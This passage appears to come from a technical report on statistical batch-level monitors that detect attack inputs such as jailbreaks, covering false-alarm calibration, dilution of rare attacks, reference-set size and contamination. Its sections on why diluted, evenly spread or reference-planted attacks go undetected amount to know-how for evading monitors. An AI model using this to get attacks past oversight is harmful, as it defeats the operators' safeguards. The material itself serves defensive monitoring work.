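Published checks mostly agree with the theory. Zhou and colleagues included batches of 50 clean images in their mixing experiment, with a false-alarm limit of 5% and 1,000 repetitions. USAD raised an alarm on 3.8% of these batches, VD on 6.0%, PCD on 5.6%, and the four MMD tests on between 3.0% and 5.0%. The standard error at a true rate of 5% is about 0.7 percentage points. In their experiments dedicated to false alarms, they split the CIFAR-10 test images in half and drew the reference set from one half and the clean batches from the other. They did the same with ImageNet, so the clean batches in both cases came from the same source as the reference set.

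Grosso and colleagues report that every method they calibrated had evenly spread p-values on clean data and a false-alarm rate that matched 5%. Their clean batches follow the reference distribution by design. As further confirmation, they note that tests with no sensitivity to an anomaly have a power of about 0.05 in their tables. This evidence is weaker because some of those entries are 0.00 or 0.01. A statistic that an anomaly pushes in the wrong direction raises fewer alarms on anomalous batches than on clean ones, so its power there does not measure its false-alarm rate.

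For text, Liu and colleagues measured the 0.3% on benign windows in a clean-versus-clean monitor, and in several of their pairings all the ordinary queries came from one benchmark. None of these figures comes from batches of a language model's hidden states.

The checks also use fairly high false-alarm rates. At a rate of one in 720, 1,000 repetitions would produce 1.4 false alarms on average, too few to distinguish the intended rate from one twice as high. Most of the checks draw items at random from a fixed collection, whereas a live monitor receives inputs that depend on one another, compares every batch with the same stored sample, may have little clean data for calibration, and tests indefinitely. Each of these conditions can change the false-alarm rate even if the clean traffic has exactly the same distribution as the reference set.

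### Dependent inputs

A batch of 300 prompts may come from only 30 users with ten prompts each. Prompts from one user tend to share a subject and a style, so the batch contains less independent information than its size suggests. If each user contributes $k$ prompts and the scores of two prompts from the same user have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the batch average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

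$$1+(k-1)\rho .$$

With ten prompts per user and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 3.7 times what it would be if the prompts were independent, so the average varies as much as it would in a batch of 81 independent prompts. A permutation test that shuffles individual prompts breaks up the groups of prompts from the same user, so it underestimates this variance. If the reference set is very large and its prompts come from many different users, a one-sided test on the average set to a 5% false-alarm rate has a true rate of about 20%.

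Dependence between tokens of a single text can raise the false-alarm rate even more. If the correlation between neighbouring tokens is 0.8 and falls off geometrically with distance, the variance of the average is nine times as large as for independent tokens. The average over a text of 300 tokens is then only as precise as an average over about 33 independent tokens, and the actual false-alarm rate of the same test is about 29%.

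The company can restore exchangeability by shuffling whole users or conversations instead of prompts, if these are independent of one another. It could also keep one prompt per user, but this discards data and would hide an attacker who sends many prompts from one account. With clean-versus-clean calibration, the clean batches must preserve the dependence, so the company should use consecutive stretches of past traffic. Three hundred prompts picked at random from a year's logs would rarely include two from the same user, so the threshold would be too low. The company could also use the wild bootstrap, as SAMMD does, but it would have to specify how far apart two prompts can be in the sequence and still be dependent.

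### One reference set for every batch

The 5% guarantee of a permutation test, like the guarantee for conformal p-values, holds only on average over all the reference sets a company might have drawn. If the stored prompts happen to score slightly low, every clean batch tested against them looks slightly high.

A test on average scores shows how much this matters. Let the scores have a variance of 1, and let the reference average be $u$ standard errors too low. The false-alarm rate of a one-sided test at 5% is then

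$$1-\Phi\!\left(1.645\sqrt{1+\frac mn}-u\sqrt{\frac mn}\right).$$

The table gives the results for batches of 300. In the last column, $u$ is 1.645, a value that one company in 20 would exceed.

| Reference inputs | Fortunate company ($u=-1.645$) | Typical company ($u=0$) | Unfortunate company ($u=1.645$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | below 0.01% | 1.0% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 4.8% | 8.3% |

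The average false-alarm rate over all companies is 5% in every row. With 300 reference inputs, however, most companies would see hardly any false alarms, and a few would see them in a quarter of their tests. The companies with few false alarms would also have lower power against attacks that raise the score.

Running more shuffles doesn't help, because the error is in the stored data. Clean-versus-clean calibration can remove it if the company compares fresh clean batches with the same reference set it uses for live ones, as SparKer's procedure does when it trains on the same reference set each time. The clean batches then look too high by the same amount as live ones, and the threshold rises to match. A larger reference set also reduces the error. Otherwise, the company can replace the reference set regularly so that no chance error persists for long.

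### Calibration batches that overlap the reference set

Fresh clean batches are often scarce, but using batches drawn from the reference set instead makes the threshold too low. Those batches resemble the reference set more closely than any live batch could.

If the scores have a variance of 1, the difference between the average score of a new clean batch of $m$ inputs and that of a reference set of $n$ inputs has a variance of $1/m+1/n$. If the batch consists of $m$ different inputs taken from the reference set, the variance is only $1/m-1/n$. With 1,000 reference inputs and batches of 300, a threshold set using batches from the reference set for a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5% gives a true rate of 11%. The true rate is 21% with 500 reference inputs and 5.5% with 10,000.

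Calibration can fail completely for other statistics, such as the average distance from each input in a batch to its nearest reference input. If a calibration batch is drawn from the reference set, every input in it has an exact copy there, so all its distances are zero and so is the threshold. New prompts almost never have exactly the same hidden state as a stored one, so every live batch would raise an alarm.

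A milder overlap probably explains LCF's excess false alarms. Grosso and colleagues describe their calibration batches as bootstrapped, meaning resampled from a limited stock of clean data. Their butterfly experiment had 1,000 reference photographs, and 300 batches of 100 without repetition would have required 30,000 more.

The remedy is to set some clean data aside and never use it as reference. Resampling this reserve is legitimate, but a reserve of 3,000 prompts contains only ten separate batches of 300 prompts, so 300 overlapping batches drawn from it determine the threshold less precisely than 300 independent batches would. Setting data aside also shrinks the reference set, so a company with only 5,000 clean prompts may do better with a permutation test, which needs no reserve.

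### Repeated testing

Even with perfect calibration, an hourly test at 5% gives $24 \times 0.05 = 1.2$ expected false alarms a day, and if the tests are independent, 71% of attack-free days have at least one. To have one false alarm a month on average, the company needs

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{30\times 24}=\frac{1}{720}\approx 0.0014 .$$

A permutation test needs at least 719 shuffles to produce a p-value as small as 1/720. With exactly 719, it raises an alarm only if the observed statistic exceeds every shuffled one. Clean-versus-clean calibration needs at least 719 clean batches, or 215,700 prompts in batches of 300. With that minimum, the threshold would be the largest of the 719 clean values, which is so uncertain that about one company in 20 would get three or more false alarms a month instead of one.

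A limit of one in 720 still leaves a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to at most 5%, the company could divide 5% by the year's 8,760 hourly tests, which gives a limit of 1 in 175,200. Zhou and colleagues suggest either successive windows or a window that slides along the traffic. Sliding windows overlap, so one odd group of prompts can set off several false alarms in a row, although the expected number of false alarms is still the number of tests times $\alpha$.

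These strict limits apply to each batch separately, which makes slow attacks hard to detect. A batch with a p-value of 0.03 doesn't raise an alarm when the limit is one in 720. Six such batches in a row are strong evidence, but the hourly test doesn't combine results across batches.

Sequential tests accumulate evidence and remain valid whenever the company chooses to stop and look. One way to build such a test is to turn each p-value $p_t$ into a factor that averages at most 1 on clean traffic, known as an e-value. A simple choice is

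$$e_t=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p_t}} .$$

A p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, and a p-value of 1 gives a factor of 0.5. The company multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product reaches $1/\alpha$. If each factor averages at most 1 given everything that came before, the probability of ever raising an alarm on clean traffic is at most $\alpha$. This result, Ville's inequality, holds for any number of batches. With a threshold of 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the monitor's whole lifetime, not per test.

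The simple product suits an investigation that starts on a known date, such as Richter and colleagues' audit of an updated model, which accumulates evidence in a similar way. It suits a permanent monitor less well, because the product shrinks while traffic is clean. After a quiet week of hourly tests it would typically be around $10^{-14}$, and an attack would have to make up all that ground before causing an alarm. The company can instead start a new product every hour and add them all up. The total follows the rule

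$$M_t=(M_{t-1}+1)\,e_t,\qquad M_0=0 .$$

On clean traffic, the total grows by at most 1 per hour on average. An alarm set to trigger at $M_t \ge 720$ therefore takes at least 720 hours on average to go off, which again means at most about one false alarm a month.

| Attack | Separate hourly tests at 1/720 | Accumulated total, starting from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Every batch has a p-value of 0.03 | No alarm | Alarm after 6 hours |
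| Every batch has a p-value of 1/720 | Alarm after 1 hour | Alarm after 3 hours |

Testing the accumulated total detects weak, persistent attacks that separate tests miss, but takes longer to detect conspicuous ones. It also needs fewer shuffles per batch, because no single p-value has to be as low as 1/720.

However, the earlier calibration problems weaken this guarantee even more than they weaken that of a single test. Each factor must average at most 1 *given the past*, so the company cannot use overlapping windows or split one user's prompts between successive batches. Reusing a reference set also violates this condition, because the set's chance error pushes successive p-values in the same direction. In the example with 300 reference inputs, the unlucky company's total would typically grow by a factor of about 1.6 every hour on clean traffic and pass 720 within a day. With 10,000 reference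 inputs and equally bad luck, the typical factor stays below 1, so the total does not grow steadily, but false alarms would still be more frequent than intended.

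## How attack rarity and reference size limit detection

Calibration controls how often clean traffic sets off an alarm. The chance of detecting an attack depends on how much the attack inputs differ from ordinary ones, what share of the batch they make up, and how many inputs the batch and the reference set each contain.

### The dilution law

Suppose a share $\eta$ of the batch comes from an attack distribution $A$ and the rest from ordinary traffic $P$, so that $Q=(1-\eta)P+\eta A$. The average position of a mixture in the kernel's space is the weighted average of its parts, $\mu_Q=(1-\eta)\mu_P+\eta\mu_A$, and subtracting $\mu_P$ leaves $\eta(\mu_A-\mu_P)$. The MMD is the length of this difference, so

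$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\eta\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,A).$$

When attacks make up 5% of a batch, the MMD is a twentieth of what it would be for a batch of only attacks. The squared MMD, which the tests estimate, is 1/400 of its value for that all-attack batch. The same reasoning applies to the mean of any score and to PCD, which compares averages of covariance matrices.

The variance discrepancy behaves less simply, because mixing two groups widens the spread by itself. Zhou and colleagues work out that

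$$V_Q-V_P=\eta\,\big[V_A-V_P+(1-\eta)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,A)\big].$$

If attacks and ordinary inputs are equally spread out but lie in different places, VD is positive for a mixed batch and zero for a batch of pure attacks. If the attacks are more tightly clustered than ordinary inputs, the terms in the bracket can cancel. With $V_A-V_P=-0.1$ and a squared MMD of 0.125, VD is zero at an attack fraction of 20%, but not at 10% or 40%.

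### A sample size that is enough

A test can only detect a gap that stands out from sampling error. For these statistics the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where

$$N=\frac{nm}{n+m}$$

is the effective sample size. Let $\Delta$ be the separation between attacks and clean data, so that the gap is $\eta\Delta$. Zhou and colleagues show that once $\eta\Delta$ exceeds a threshold of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)/N}$, the probability of missing the attack is at most of order $e^{-CN\eta^2\Delta^2}$ for some constant $C$. Up to constants, the miss rate therefore stays below a chosen limit $\beta$ when

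$$N\eta^2\Delta^2\ \ge\ \log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\beta .$$

They state this informally, for VD and PCD separately and not for the combined USAD statistic. For VD, $\Delta$ is the absolute value of the bracketed expression above, so it can change with $\eta$. If $\Delta$ stays the same, halving the attack fraction quadruples the required $N$.

Since $1/N=1/n+1/m$, $N$ is always smaller than both $n$ and $m$, so beyond a certain point, more traffic cannot make up for a small reference set. In the table, all the constants are 1, with $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\Delta=0.5$.

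| Attack fraction | $N$ needed | Batch needed with 3,000 reference inputs | Batch needed with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 339 | 382 | 351 |
| 10% | 2,120 | 7,200 | 2,700 |
| 9% | 2,620 | 20,500 | 3,500 |
| 8% | 3,310 | No batch is large enough | 5,000 |
| 5% | 8,480 | No batch is large enough | 55,700 |

With 3,000 reference inputs, the required batch size almost triples as the share of attacks falls from 10% to 9%, and below about 8.4% no batch size satisfies the bound. By contrast, the company with 10,000 reference inputs and batches of 300 has an $N$ of 291, so a larger reference set would hardly help. It would need larger batches to find rarer attacks.

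The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a test may still detect an attack when no batch is large enough to satisfy the bound. Zhou and colleagues' measurements suggest that constants of 1 are far too pessimistic for VD. In one experiment with 50 reference images and batches of 50, $N$ was 25. The FGSM attack changed the spread by 0.14, for which the bound would require an $N$ of about 270, yet VD detected 79% of the batches. PGD changed the spread by 0.08, which would require an $N$ of about 830, and VD still detected 65%.

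### Why a small reference set limits every test

Because the bound is loose, it takes a separate argument to show that the reference set limits detection. Even if the batch is unlimited and the company learns $Q$ exactly, it still knows $P$ only through $n$ stored inputs, so a difference between the batch and the reference set has two possible explanations. Ordinary traffic may follow $P$, with a share $\eta$ of attacks in the batch. Or ordinary traffic may always have followed $Q$, in which case the batch is clean and the reference set happens to contain unusually few of the inputs that are more common in the batch.

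In the second case the null hypothesis is true, so a valid test raises an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. The batch has the same distribution in both cases, so only the $n$ stored inputs can distinguish them. The power in the first case is therefore at most $\alpha$ plus the total variation distance between $n$ draws from $P$ and $n$ draws from $Q$. A standard inequality gives

$$\text{power}\ \le\ \alpha+\tfrac12\sqrt{(1+\eta^2\sigma^2)^n-1},\qquad \sigma^2=\int\left(\frac{a(x)}{p(x)}-1\right)^2p(x)\,dx,$$

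where $a$ and $p$ are the densities of attacks and ordinary inputs. The quantity $\sigma^2$, the chi-squared divergence, is large when attacks are common where ordinary inputs are rare. With $\sigma^2=1$, an attack fraction of 1% and a 5% false-alarm limit, power cannot exceed 14% with 300 reference inputs, 21% with 1,000 or 35% with 3,000. These limits hold for every test and every batch size, unless the company has other grounds for ruling out the second explanation.

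Published theory is consistent with this. *On High Dimensional Behaviour of Some Two-Sample Tests Based on Ball Divergence* (2022) proves, for a squared distance other than the MMD, that no test can reliably detect separations of a smaller order than $(1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt m)^2$, where $n$ is the reference size and $m$ is the batch size. An unlimited batch removes only the $1/\sqrt m$ term, so the reference size still limits what a test can detect.

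Stored attack examples would ease the problem but not remove it. Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*, consider a physicist who has $n$ simulated ordinary collisions, $n$ simulated collisions with a new particle, and $m$ real collisions, of which a small share $\eta$ may contain the particle. If the MMD between the two kinds is $\epsilon$, then in the worst case every test needs $m$ to be at least of order $1/(\epsilon\eta)^2$. However large $m$ is, every test also needs $n$ to be at least of order $1/\epsilon^2$, up to factors that depend on the kernel. This minimum does not rise as the particle becomes rarer, but the guarantee for their own test requires $n$ of order $1/(\epsilon\eta)^2$ as well.

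### Rare attacks in empty regions

The $1/\eta^2$ rule is too pessimistic for attacks that look unlike anything in ordinary traffic. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reports that the MMD test is rate-optimal when separation is measured by the MMD itself. With a fixed kernel, however, it is not optimal for natural classes of differences measured by chi-squared divergence, which is the measure used in the power limit above.

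*Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal, 2024) considers how to detect a few diseased cells among many blood cells. It starts with the ideal case, in which the tester knows the densities of both healthy and diseased cells. In general, the smallest detectable share of diseased cells shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the batch size. With $\sigma^2=1$, 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, that share is about 9.3% in a batch of 1,000. Detection is much easier if diseased cells fall in a region where healthy cells never do, because a single one is conclusive. The smallest detectable share then shrinks as $1/m$, and in a batch of 1,000, a share of 0.23% gives a 90% chance of at least one diseased cell.

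A company with a finite reference set cannot be sure that a region is empty. If none of 3,000 reference inputs falls in it, up to about 0.1% of ordinary traffic might still do so. A permutation test takes this into account. Suppose the company picks the region beforehand, no reference input lies in it, and $k$ batch inputs do. The p-value is the chance that a random relabelling puts all $k$ of them in the batch, which is approximately

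$$\left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^k .$$

With 10,000 reference inputs and a batch of 300, one such input gives a p-value of 0.029 and raises an alarm at the 5% level. With 3,000 reference inputs and a batch of 7,200, an alarm requires nine such inputs, or 0.125% of the batch. As the batch grows, the required share approaches $3/n$, which is 0.1% for $n = 3{,}000$ reference inputs. Reference size still limits how small this share can be, but the limit is more than 80 times lower than the 8.4% in the earlier illustration.

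Learned local tests have an advantage here, as SparKer did when 1% of the pictures were striped, but searching for the region raises the threshold.

### What happens to power in mixed batches

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of dilution by mixing clean images into batches of 50. They attacked a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, using PGD at 4 of 255 intensity levels.

| Test | 100% attacks | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
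|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.778 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.350 |
| MMDAgg | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.548 | 0.096 |
| MMD-DUAL | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.806 | 0.274 | 0.068 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.908 | 0.682 | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.050 |
| PCD | 0.996 | 0.952 | 0.356 | 0.142 | 0.066 |
| SAMMD | 0.828 | 0.620 | 0.344 | 0.196 | 0.052 |

When 80% of the images were clean, every test except VD and USAD had a detection rate close to the 5% false-alarm rate. USAD detected less than half as many batches as VD alone, probably because PCD had almost no signal left but still added noise to the combined statistic.

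A batch of 50 images with 20% attacks contains ten attack images and forty clean ones. Adding the clean images to the ten attacks cuts USAD's power from 1.000 to 0.350 and MMD-DUAL's from 0.752 to 0.068. The bound predicts this kind of loss. For $k$ attacks in a batch of $m$ images and a large reference set, $N\eta^2$ is roughly $k^2/m$, so increasing the batch from 10 to 50 images without adding attacks reduces it to a fifth.

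If the attack fraction stays constant, a larger batch improves detection up to a point. In a second experiment with a stronger attack (8 levels), Zhou and colleagues kept the reference set at 100 images and increased the batch from 50 to 1,000.

| Attack fraction and test | 50 images | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, USAD | 0.650 | 0.839 | 0.889 | 0.928 | 0.961 |
| 10%, MMD-DUAL | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.378 | 0.511 | 0.578 |
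| 5%, USAD | 0.150 | 0.273 | 0.319 | 0.366 | 0.396 |
| 5%, MMD-DUAL | 0.056 | 0.067 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.056 |
| 2%, USAD | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.111 |
| Effective sample size $N$ | 33 | 50 | 67 | 83 | 91 |

Increasing traffic twentyfold raised $N$ less than threefold, and USAD still missed most attacks at an attack fraction of 5%. By the quadratic rule, matching the power of 0.650 at half the attack fraction would take an $N$ of about 133, which is impossible with 100 reference images. USAD's rejection rate never exceeded 0.089 at an attack fraction of 1%, and the other three MMD tests never exceeded 0.072 even at 10%.

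Two details make the smaller figures less precise. Zhou and colleagues round the number of attack images down, so "5%" of 50 images is two images, or 4%. The MMD-DUAL figures are all multiples of 1/90, which doesn't fit the 500 tests per entry they describe. If each entry comes from only 90 tests, the difference between 0.056 and 0.144 could easily be chance.

Language models show the same dependence on the attack fraction, although the evidence does not come from hidden states. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, look for prompts that lead a coding model to write insecure code. Their detector, CodeSIFT, has the model answer each prompt and estimates how far the model's parameters would move if training gave that answer extra weight. A one-sided t-test then compares the batch's average estimate with that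 of a benign reference set. Because the test compares averages, the gap shrinks in proportion to the attack fraction $\eta$.

The experiments used three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the measured false-alarm rate stayed close to the set limit for limits between 1% and 9%. On prompts about logins and access rights, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.6 and 0.85 at the lowest attack fraction and close to 1 at 40% to 50%. On a more varied set about cloud and network security, it peaked between 0.88 and 0.98. Small batches gave weaker results. The area under the curve covers all thresholds, so a test with an area of 0.85 can still have low power at a strict false-alarm limit.

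### Grouping traffic by account or topic

A company can choose which inputs to test together, even though it cannot control how many attacks arrive. Liu and colleagues note that a window may hold the queries of one account, a group of accounts or the whole stream. If all the attacks come from one of $G$ equally active accounts, testing that account separately multiplies $\eta$ by $G$ and divides $m$ by $G$. With a large reference set, this increases $N\eta^2$ by a factor of about $G$.

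Suppose 30 accounts send 100 prompts each, and 100 of the 3,000 prompts are attacks. The reference set has 10,000 prompts, $\Delta$ is 0.5, and all constants are again 1. A Bonferroni correction lowers the 5% limit to 1 in 600 for each account.

| What the company tests | Attack fraction in the affected group | $N\eta^2\Delta^2$ | Value the bound requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 prompts together | 3.3% | 0.64 | 5.3 |
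| Each account; one sends all the attacks | 100% | 24.8 | 8.7 |
| Each account; two send 50 attacks each | 50% | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| Each account; all send equal shares | 3.3% | 0.03 | 8.7 |

When one account sends all the attacks, testing each account separately helps detection much more than the stricter limit hurts it. But attacks spread over all the accounts are harder to detect by account than in the pooled traffic. The company can cover both cases by running both tests and splitting the 5% between them, which adds only 0.7 to each requirement. If the alarm is for one account, the company also knows which source to throttle, one of the responses that Zhou and colleagues suggest.

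Testing each account separately is slow and takes a lot of computation. An account that sends ten prompts an hour takes ten hours to fill a batch of 100 prompts. With 10,000 accounts, the p-value threshold for each test is 1 in 200,000, so a permutation test needs at least 199,999 shuffles per account.

Most accounts also differ from average traffic for harmless reasons. A law firm that sends only contracts would fail a test against the general reference set every time. The company could instead compute the same statistic for many clean accounts and rank the new account among them. This is valid if clean accounts are exchangeable, even when the prompts within an account are not. The company then needs enough clean accounts rather than enough clean prompts, and a false-positive limit of 1 in 600 requires at least 599 clean accounts.

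Grouping by topic is another way to handle harmless differences. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, test whether the data have changed *given* some context that is allowed to vary. Their method can detect a change within a subpopulation while ignoring changes in how common each subpopulation is. In the simplest form of this approach, a company would compare new medical questions only with stored medical questions.

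Testing each topic separately divides the reference set. If 10,000 reference prompts split evenly into ten topics, $N$ stays below 1,000 in each. With $\Delta=0.5$ and the 5% limit shared among ten tests, the bound then requires attacks to make up at least 17.4% of a topic, even with unlimited traffic. If all the attacks fall in one topic, that minimum is 1.7% of total traffic, compared with 4.6% for a pooled test. If the attacks are spread evenly over the topics, the pooled test is much better. The separation may also shrink, because attacks on a medical model can resemble ordinary medical questions far more than they resemble average traffic.

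The company could also use an algorithm to find the group. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) does this for images made by generative models. Its method searches for the subset of images and network nodes whose activations are together the most anomalous, alternating between finding the best images for a given set of nodes and the best nodes for a given set of images. A batch of 300 images has about $10^{90}$ subsets, but a property of the score reduces the candidates to 300 at each image step. The search needs no account labels and could group attacks that an attacker has spread over many accounts, if they activate the same nodes. As with SparKer, the company would have to run the same search on clean batches to set the threshold.

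## What the reference set must contain

The detection limits above assume that the stored prompts contain no attacks and otherwise match ordinary traffic. Both assumptions matter because a two-sample test has only the stored sample to define what is normal, and the departures it detects may or may not be attacks. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* describes its test on a language model's hidden states as "requiring only an attack-free reference". Zhou and colleagues add that the reference set must represent the traffic on which the monitor will run. A company can rarely be sure of both. Its own logs match its traffic but may contain attacks, while a published collection of harmless prompts is probably cleaner but comes from other people with other purposes.

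### Attacks in the reference set

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the reference set comes from the same attack distribution $A$ that supplies a share $\eta$ of the batch. The average positions of the two samples in the kernel's space are then

$$\mu_{\text{ref}}=(1-\varepsilon)\mu_P+\varepsilon\mu_A \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_Q=(1-\eta)\mu_P+\eta\mu_A .$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves $(\eta-\varepsilon)(\mu_A-\mu_P)$, so the MMD that the test measures is

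$$|\eta-\varepsilon|\;\mathrm{MMD}(P,A).$$

If the attack was already running at the same rate when the company collected its reference set, the batch and the reference set contain the same fraction of attacks, and no amount of data will reveal the attack. If the rate is $\varepsilon=2\%$ in the reference set and $\eta=5\%$ in the batch, the difference is 3%. The sample-size bound grows with the inverse square of this difference, so the company needs $(5/3)^2$, or about 2.8, times as much data as it would with an attack-free reference set. In the earlier illustration, the effective sample size required at 5% rises from 8,480 to about 23,600, which no batch can supply if the reference set has 10,000 inputs.

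The two statistics in USAD suffer in the same way. PCD compares averages, so it shrinks by the same factor as the MMD. For VD, the difference in spread becomes

$$(\eta-\varepsilon)\,\big[V_A-V_P+(1-\eta-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,A)\big],$$

which is also zero when the two rates are equal.

Contamination does less harm if the old attacks are of a different kind from the new ones. Let the reference set contain a share $\varepsilon$ of attacks from another distribution $B$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the directions in which $A$ and $B$ lie from ordinary traffic. If both lie at the same distance, the measured MMD is that distance multiplied by

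$$\sqrt{\eta^2+\varepsilon^2-2\eta\varepsilon\cos\theta}.$$

With a Gaussian kernel, even unrelated attacks are not quite perpendicular, because both replace ordinary inputs. Suppose two ordinary inputs have an average similarity of 0.3, two attacks of the same kind have 0.6, and inputs of different kinds have almost none. Then $\cos\theta$ is $0.3/0.9$, or one third. A 5% attack measured against a reference set with 2% of the other kind looks like a 4.7% attack, and the company needs about 12% more data, compared with 178% more if the 2% were the same kind. The scaffolded and direct jailbreaks that the test on hidden states separated lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so old attacks from one group should do little to hide new ones from the other.

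Attacks in the reference set do the most damage to tests that look for attacks in regions where ordinary inputs never fall. Suppose 3 of 300 prompts in a batch lie in a region chosen beforehand. If none of the 10,000 reference prompts lie there, the p-value is about 1 in 40,000, the chance that a random relabelling puts all three in the batch. If 50 attacks among the reference prompts also lie there, the p-value rises to about 0.2. A contamination rate of 0.5% is therefore enough to make the result non-significant, even though attacks are twice as common in the batch as in the reference set.

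In clean-versus-clean calibration, contamination can also raise the threshold. With 300 calibration batches and a 5% limit, the threshold is near the 15th largest value. If 20 of the batches come from periods when attackers were active, and these have the 20 largest values, an attack batch sets the threshold. A new attack must then be stronger than about a quarter of the old ones to raise an alarm. The same number of attack prompts spread thinly over all 300 batches would raise the threshold much less. Using consecutive stretches of past traffic preserves the dependence between prompts, but it also keeps bursts of attack prompts concentrated in a few batches.

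### Effects on false alarms

Attacks in the reference set can make false alarms rarer or more frequent, depending on the test. Suppose attacks raise a score by two standard deviations and make up 2% of the reference set, so the reference average is 0.04 standard deviations too high. With 10,000 reference prompts and clean batches of 300, a one-sided test for high averages at a 5% limit has a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A two-sided test has a rate of about 10%, because clean batches tend to average below the reference. The MMD test behaves like the two-sided one because it responds to differences in any direction.

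Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analysed the one-sided case for conformal p-values, which rank a single input's score among those of the reference inputs. If the reference set has $n_0$ ordinary inputs and $n_1$ outliers, an ordinary new input satisfies

$$\Pr(p\le\alpha)\;\le\;\alpha-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,\big(1-\alpha-F\big),$$

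where $F$ is the expected share of those outliers that score no higher than the alarm threshold. If the outliers mostly have high scores, $F$ is small and the false-alarm rate falls below $\alpha$.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 reference prompts are attacks and they all score above every ordinary prompt. At a 5% false-alarm limit, 500 reference prompts score above the threshold. Of these, 300 are ordinary, so the false-alarm rate is 300 in 9,800, or 3.1%, and new attacks of the same kind still raise an alarm. At a 1% limit, only 100 reference prompts score above the threshold, and all of them are attacks. There are then almost no false alarms, but the monitor misses half of the new attacks, even though the score separates attacks from ordinary prompts perfectly. Contamination therefore reduces power most when the intended false-alarm rate is lower than the contamination rate, as it usually is for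 a monitor that tests every prompt.

An attacker might instead plant inputs with low scores. Then $F$ can reach 1, and by the formula the false-alarm rate can rise above $\alpha$, to at most $\alpha\,(1+n_1/(n_0+1))$. In the example, this is 5.1% instead of 5%. The limit holds for a score function fixed beforehand. If the company also fits the score to contaminated data, the score may get worse at detecting attacks, as Bashari and colleagues observed in their experiments.

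### Kernel tests that allow for corrupted data

The permutation test on the MMD has no comparable protection. A contaminated reference set makes the reference and batch inputs non-exchangeable even when the batch is clean, so the false-alarm rate can exceed its limit. Liu and Briol (2024) found a related weakness in kernel tests of whether data follow a given model: the tests are not robust to mild departures from it.

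Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, restore the guarantee by raising the threshold. Their test assumes that an adversary may have replaced up to $r$ of the pooled inputs with anything at all. This is a stronger adversary than the random mixtures considered so far, because it can choose which inputs to replace after seeing the data. The user fixes $r$ in advance, and the test raises an alarm only if

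$$T>q_{1-\alpha}+2r\Delta_T .$$

Here $T$ is the observed statistic, $q_{1-\alpha}$ is the usual permutation threshold, and the sensitivity $\Delta_T$ is the most that changing one input can alter the statistic under any relabelling. The factor of two appears because replacing $r$ inputs can move the observed statistic and the permutation threshold by at most $r\Delta_T$ each. The false-alarm rate then stays at or below $\alpha$ for any sample size. Schrab and Kim also prove that, when differences are measured in MMD, no test with this protection can detect differences of a smaller order of magnitude than this one can.

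The protection makes a monitor much less sensitive. With a Gaussian kernel, changing one input moves the MMD estimate (the distance itself, not its square) by at most $\sqrt2$ divided by the size of the smaller sample. If both samples have 10,000 inputs and $r$ is 200, the threshold rises by 0.057. The MMD with this kernel cannot exceed $\sqrt2$, so even the most conspicuous attack would have to make up more than 4% of the batch to be detected. If the distance between attacks and ordinary traffic is 0.5 and the 200 corrupted inputs are attacks of the same kind, the attack fraction must exceed about 13%.

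With 10,000 reference inputs and a batch of 300, the threshold rises by 1.89, which is above the largest possible MMD, so the test can never raise an alarm. This happens because the test allows for 200 corrupted inputs anywhere in the pooled data, so its null hypothesis includes a clean batch in which 200 of the 300 prompts have been replaced with attacks. A company that knows that only the reference set is corrupted could in principle use a smaller correction, because a shuffle almost never puts all 200 corrupted inputs in the batch. As it stands, the method suits comparisons of large samples of similar size, such as two months of traffic, when the company is looking for changes much larger than the contamination.

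### A clean sample from the wrong population

An attack-free reference set can still cause false alarms if it differs from live traffic in language, length or topic. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect on images, using CIFAR-10 for the reference set and CIFAR-10.1, a newer imitation of it, for the batches. With 100 reference images and batches of 50, PCD raised an alarm on 7.77% of the harmless batches and VD on 9.75%, compared with an intended 5%. Both detected every batch of images that PGD had altered by up to 4 of 255 intensity levels.

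Zhou and colleagues call the two statistics reasonably robust to this shift, but that apparent robustness is partly due to the small samples. Suppose the excess alarms for VD reflect a real difference in spread and the estimated difference is approximately normal. An alarm rate of 9.75% then corresponds to a difference of about 0.64 standard errors. With 10,000 reference images and batches of 300, the same difference would be about 1.9 standard errors, and VD would raise an alarm on nearly half of the harmless batches.

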